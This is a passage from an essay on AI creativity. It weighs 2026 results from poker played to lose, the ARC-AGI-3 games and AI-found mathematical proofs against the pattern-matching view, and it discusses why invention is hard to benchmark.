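| Hyperpolation | Only if every game in training rewarded winning | Yes, relative to the game; less so relative to training on other games | Unclear, because ideas have no agreed coordinates |
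| Boden's types | Exploration | Exploration or combination, new to the player only | Combination in several proofs; possibly transformation for Unique Games |
| Reuse of a stored answer | Would lose | Would usually fail, as when GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout | Impossible if no proof existed; disputed for the Navier–Stokes method |
| Good knowledge and exact feedback | Both present | Feedback partly exact; knowledge of the game's rules absent | Both present |

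Pattern matching, in the narrow sense of reusing stored answers, cannot explain the best results of 2026 in any of the three cases, although this is disputed for Navier–Stokes. A system that bets on its strong hands out of habit will win at poker when the goal is to lose, and Claude had no stored proof of the Riemann hypothesis to retrieve.

These examples may not all be equally creative. Losing at poker on purpose takes little imagination, although several systems failed at it. The strongest evidence of creativity comes from the proofs in which the obvious approach had stalled and the model took another one. These proofs meet both of ARC Prize's conditions, so they are consistent with its prediction about where AI reasoning will succeed. They count against the further claim that, where AI reasoning succeeds, it only replays reasoning from its training. That claim could still hold if "reasoning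 from its training" covers any argument that someone could build from known steps, but human proofs would fit that description too.

### Problems that people chose

In all these mathematical results, a person had stated the problem, and everyone agreed on what counted as a solution. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether AI can find new methods, and weaker evidence about whether it can find new goals or cope when the definition of success changes.

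The distinction is not absolute, because a long proof contains many smaller goals that nobody has stated. When asked for a proof about colouring the plane, the model had to choose, without being told, to prove a link between ordinary colourings and well-behaved ones. But it could evaluate that step by whether it helped with the original problem, just as a player of ls20 can evaluate a change to a key's shape by whether the exit opens.

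Several mathematicians regard choosing problems as a large part of their work. In the responses that Proofs and Prompts collected, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also think about what the good conjectures should be. Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries, and says these problems have only the value that people have given them. A system that works through a list of 4,000 problems benefits from the judgement of everyone who thought those problems worth posing.

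Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, makes a related point about definitions. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right preliminaries. Nobody could have set the preliminaries as a problem beforehand, because stating the theorem required them. A checker can confirm that a definition makes sense and that the proofs using it are valid, but not that the definition was worth making.

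ARC-AGI-4, the successor to the ARC-AGI-3 games, targets an "invention gap". The phrase seems to mean the gap between solving a problem somebody has set and inventing something new and worthwhile. This would fit the purpose of the series, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people, with a new version each time the gap moves. The ARC-AGI-3 games already require players to work out the goal, but the designers wrote a winning condition into every level, so players can't choose a different goal.

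Invention is hard to test because a benchmark needs a score, and a score gives the system a goal. If designers reward unusual answers, a system can produce novel nonsense. If they reward useful answers, they have to specify a use, which turns invention back into problem-solving. Designers could instead let a system devise tools or concepts first, and only then reveal the tasks on which it can use them. Mathematicians judge definitions in much the same way, by how much they shorten and clarify proofs that nobody had in mind when the definitions were written.
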